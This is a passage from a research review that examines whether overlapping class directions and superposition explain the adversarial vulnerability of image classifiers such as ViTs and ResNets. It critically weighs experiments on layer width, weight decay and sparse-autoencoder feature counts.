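The correlation falls in every row as the narrow layer widens. The three designs process images differently (MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor attention), so the trend is not specific to transformers. Lost accuracy does not explain the trend either. The ViT's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images drops from 89 per cent with ten dimensions to 59 per cent with two, but ResNet-50 still gets 94.5 per cent right with two dimensions and shows the same trend. With four times the budget, the ViT's correlation on CIFAR-10 still falls, from 0.78 to 0.30.

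### How much the correlation shows

Both profiles apply the same class directions to a movement of the narrow layer. The measured profile uses, to a first approximation, the movement that the perturbation causes, while the predicted profile uses the ideal movement, w_t − w_s. The correlation is therefore high when the attack moves the narrow layer in roughly the ideal direction.

In two dimensions, "roughly" covers a lot. Take the hexagon of six classes again, with an attack from class 1 to class 2:

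| Movement of the narrow layer | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along w_2 − w_1, as predicted | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 30 degrees off, towards class 2 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.95 |
| 60 degrees off, straight along w_2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.73 |

As a rough baseline for the published figures, suppose the narrow layer moved in a random direction, subject only to the target gaining on the source. With evenly spread classes, the correlation would average about 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.50 in three and 0.38 in five. The ViT's figures for CIFAR-10 exceed this baseline, at 0.89, 0.81 and 0.59, but part of their downward trend would appear for any successful attack. For CIFAR-100, the baseline is only about 0.18 in 20 dimensions and 0.08 in 100, compared with measured values of 0.61 and 0.34. The CIFAR-100 correlations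 are lower but more impressive, because they are more than three times the baseline.

The correlation of 0.16 for CIFAR-10 in ten dimensions has a different explanation. The average absolute cosine between class directions is 0.12, close to the 1/9 that ten classes would have if every pair overlapped equally. As in the triangle, equal overlaps would make the predicted entry for every unrelated class zero, so there is little variation in the predicted entries to correlate with.

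One objection to the toy alignment test is that PGD would find the predicted direction in any linear classifier. This objection also applies here, but less strongly. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which pushes the narrow layer's activations towards w_t − w_s in any network with linear class readouts. However, the many nonlinear layers before the narrow layer could have made its activations move in a very different direction, and the correlations show that these layers often don't do this.

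The profiles also do not show how much of an attack's success depends on the overlaps, which the toy model could measure. In the argmax classifier, changing the evidence for unrelated classes helps the target overtake the source. In the image test, the profile records changes in the unrelated readouts, but a fall in the horse readout does not by itself help change the prediction from truck to car. The correlation shows only that attacks disturb other classes in the pattern that the overlaps predict.

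### Resemblance between classes

The same classes also tended to overlap in networks trained from different seeds. Stevinson and colleagues compared the cosines between class directions across seeds and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 for every data set and width. Argmax classifiers trained on independent data had been far less consistent. Classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs, have closer directions.

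A further experiment suggests that confusion between classes produces this order. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a ViT pretrained on about 15 million other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100 per cent. The classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between seeds. Apparently, when a network hardly ever confuses two classes, training does not favour putting any particular pair side by side.

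If shared overlaps explain transfer in image classifiers as they do in the toy models, attacks should transfer less well between these pretrained networks than between networks trained from scratch. The published image experiments compare overlaps across seeds but do not test how well attacks transfer.

Resemblance between classes also makes it harder to attribute the overlaps to a shortage of space. The ViT had 100 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so it could have placed them all at right angles. The average absolute cosine was still 0.06, several times the 0.01 of an evenly spaced arrangement, and the correlation between the profiles was 0.34. Some classes probably overlap because they share visible properties such as fur or wheels. A perturbation that adds a hint of fur would raise the scores of several animal classes at once in a network of any width.

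### Compression through weight decay

Most image classifiers have no artificially narrow layer. To test whether the pattern appears without one, Stevinson and colleagues trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with the full 384 dimensions and increasing weight decay. They estimated how many dimensions each network used by counting the principal components, the directions of greatest variation, needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the hidden layer.

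| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation rises as the effective dimension falls, as it did when the experimenters narrowed the layer themselves, but the two series differ in detail. An inserted layer of five dimensions gave a correlation of 0.59, whereas nine effective dimensions gave 0.68 here. The largest jump, from 0.40 to 0.68, occurs between ten effective dimensions and nine, although nine are still enough for ten classes with equal overlaps. The 95 per cent threshold may include several directions in which the hidden layer barely varies, so the classes could be more crowded than the effective dimension suggests. Publishing the overlaps between the class directions for each network would show whether they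 are.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularisation may inadvertently create adversarial vulnerability. Their experiment does not test this, because it reports the shape of the attacks but not how often they succeed. The high correlations require unusually strong weight decay. At a weight decay of 0.1, which they used in their other image experiments, the correlation was only 0.14. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a similar threshold in language models. The attention matrices stayed close to full rank at the default weight decay of 0.1, but 1.0 roughly halved the rank of some.

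Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that compressed networks are easier to attack. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, they encouraged networks to concentrate their weights in a few neurons or directions. Accuracy under attack fell in fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and a ViT, and the effect persisted under adversarial training.

In Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, a layer that concentrates its weights in a few directions stretches changes along those directions more, so a small perturbation grows as it passes through the network. This explanation does not involve overlapping features. In the fully connected networks, they held the overall size of each layer's weights fixed, which rules out larger weights as the reason. Strong weight decay could increase both this stretching and the overlap between classes, so an experiment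 would have to measure the two separately, along with accuracy under attack, to show which matters.

### Accuracy under attack barely changes with width

For the inserted layer, Stevinson and colleagues did measure accuracy under attack. They wanted to rule out that compression simply makes a network worse at everything, so they also tested the ViTs on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated weather. The accuracies are in per cent:

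| Width of the layer | Average absolute cosine between classes | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images | Attacked as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 | 15 |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with accuracy on clean images, staying at about 86 per cent of it. Accuracy on attacked images stays between 11.5 and 13.8 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues argue that if vulnerability were a general effect of low capacity, accuracy on corrupted and attacked images would have declined together. They take the difference as a sign of a targeted geometric mechanism.

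The same results fit that mechanism poorly. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average cosine between classes by four fifths and nearly removed the predicted pattern from the attacks, but it raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. The widest network kept a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack than the narrowest did. In the argmax classifier, by contrast, removing the compression made nearly all attacks fail.

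At ten dimensions, the class directions are close to the equal arrangement in which interference cannot change the ranking of two classes in the argmax task. The attacks still fooled the network on roughly 85 per cent of the images it otherwise classified correctly, so most of that vulnerability must arise before the final step. The overlaps between classes affect how an attack changes the readouts, but reducing them at this layer did not make the network less vulnerable.

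Superposition could still be responsible, because the 12 earlier layers may hold many overlapping features that the experiment didn't change. The networks may also rely on fragile patterns in the images. If the easiest weakness to exploit is in an earlier layer, widening the last one won't help. This might also be why the result differs from that of Barsbey and colleagues, who compressed layers throughout the network.

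The attack budget may be too large to show a smaller effect. Accuracy falls to about 12 per cent, so the network misclassifies most images at every width, and the test can barely show whether some were easier to attack than others. This also weakens the argument about capacity, since accuracy under attack could not fall much further. Measuring the smallest budget that fools the network on each image would avoid the problem. Repeating the comparison on adversarially trained ViTs would also help, because their earlier layers should be harder to exploit, making any effect of the final layer easier to see.

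### Active features in ResNet18

Looking for interference in earlier layers requires an estimate of their features. This usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activity from a few of many candidate features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders at several depths of a ResNet18 that classifies ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder had eight times as many candidate features as its layer had dimensions.

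They reasoned that an attack based on interference should activate more features than a clean image does, because each feature can be a target and also a means of reaching targets in the next layer. They counted active features for 100,000 images per condition, using PGD and the single-step sign attack:

| Part of the network | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
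| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126 | 128 | 351 | 2.8 |

The single-step attack activates more extra features than PGD in the first layer, but its effect fades to a factor of 1.02 by the last stage, where PGD's effect is largest. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps can better exploit interference that accumulates from layer to layer.

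The counts fit that account, but other processes could produce them. An attacked image may activate features of the new class while those of the original class remain active, which would raise the count even if no features overlapped. PGD also pushes the hidden layer into states that clean images never produce, and a sparse autoencoder may need many features to reconstruct an unfamiliar state. Bereska and colleagues warn that such feature counts depend on the distribution of the measured activity.

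A check by Stevinson and colleagues partly addresses the second concern. In a different network, a large ViT, they replaced the activity of one layer at a time with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. When they replaced layer 2, 5 or 8, 98 to 99 per cent of attacked images stayed misclassified, compared with 89 per cent for layer 11. The reconstruction therefore preserves most of what makes an attack work, although some of the active features could still be artefacts.

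The single-step attack activates almost no extra features in the last stage, so if it often fools the network, attacks can succeed with almost none. Gorton and Lewis do not report how often each attack succeeded. Comparing successful and failed attacks with the same budget would show whether the extra features accompany success, and testing random noise of the same size would show how many appear without an attack.

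Gorton and Lewis also compared ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained at different strengths. With the number of active features held fixed, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate. They could think of no other cause.

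A result from Bereska and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the effective number of features by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared in networks a quarter as wide. The two studies used different images and different metrics, and neither reconstruction error nor the number of features measures how much the features overlap. Applying both metrics to the same networks would show whether the results conflict. Testing the cause would still require changing the overlaps inside an image classifier and then attacking it, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for doing so.
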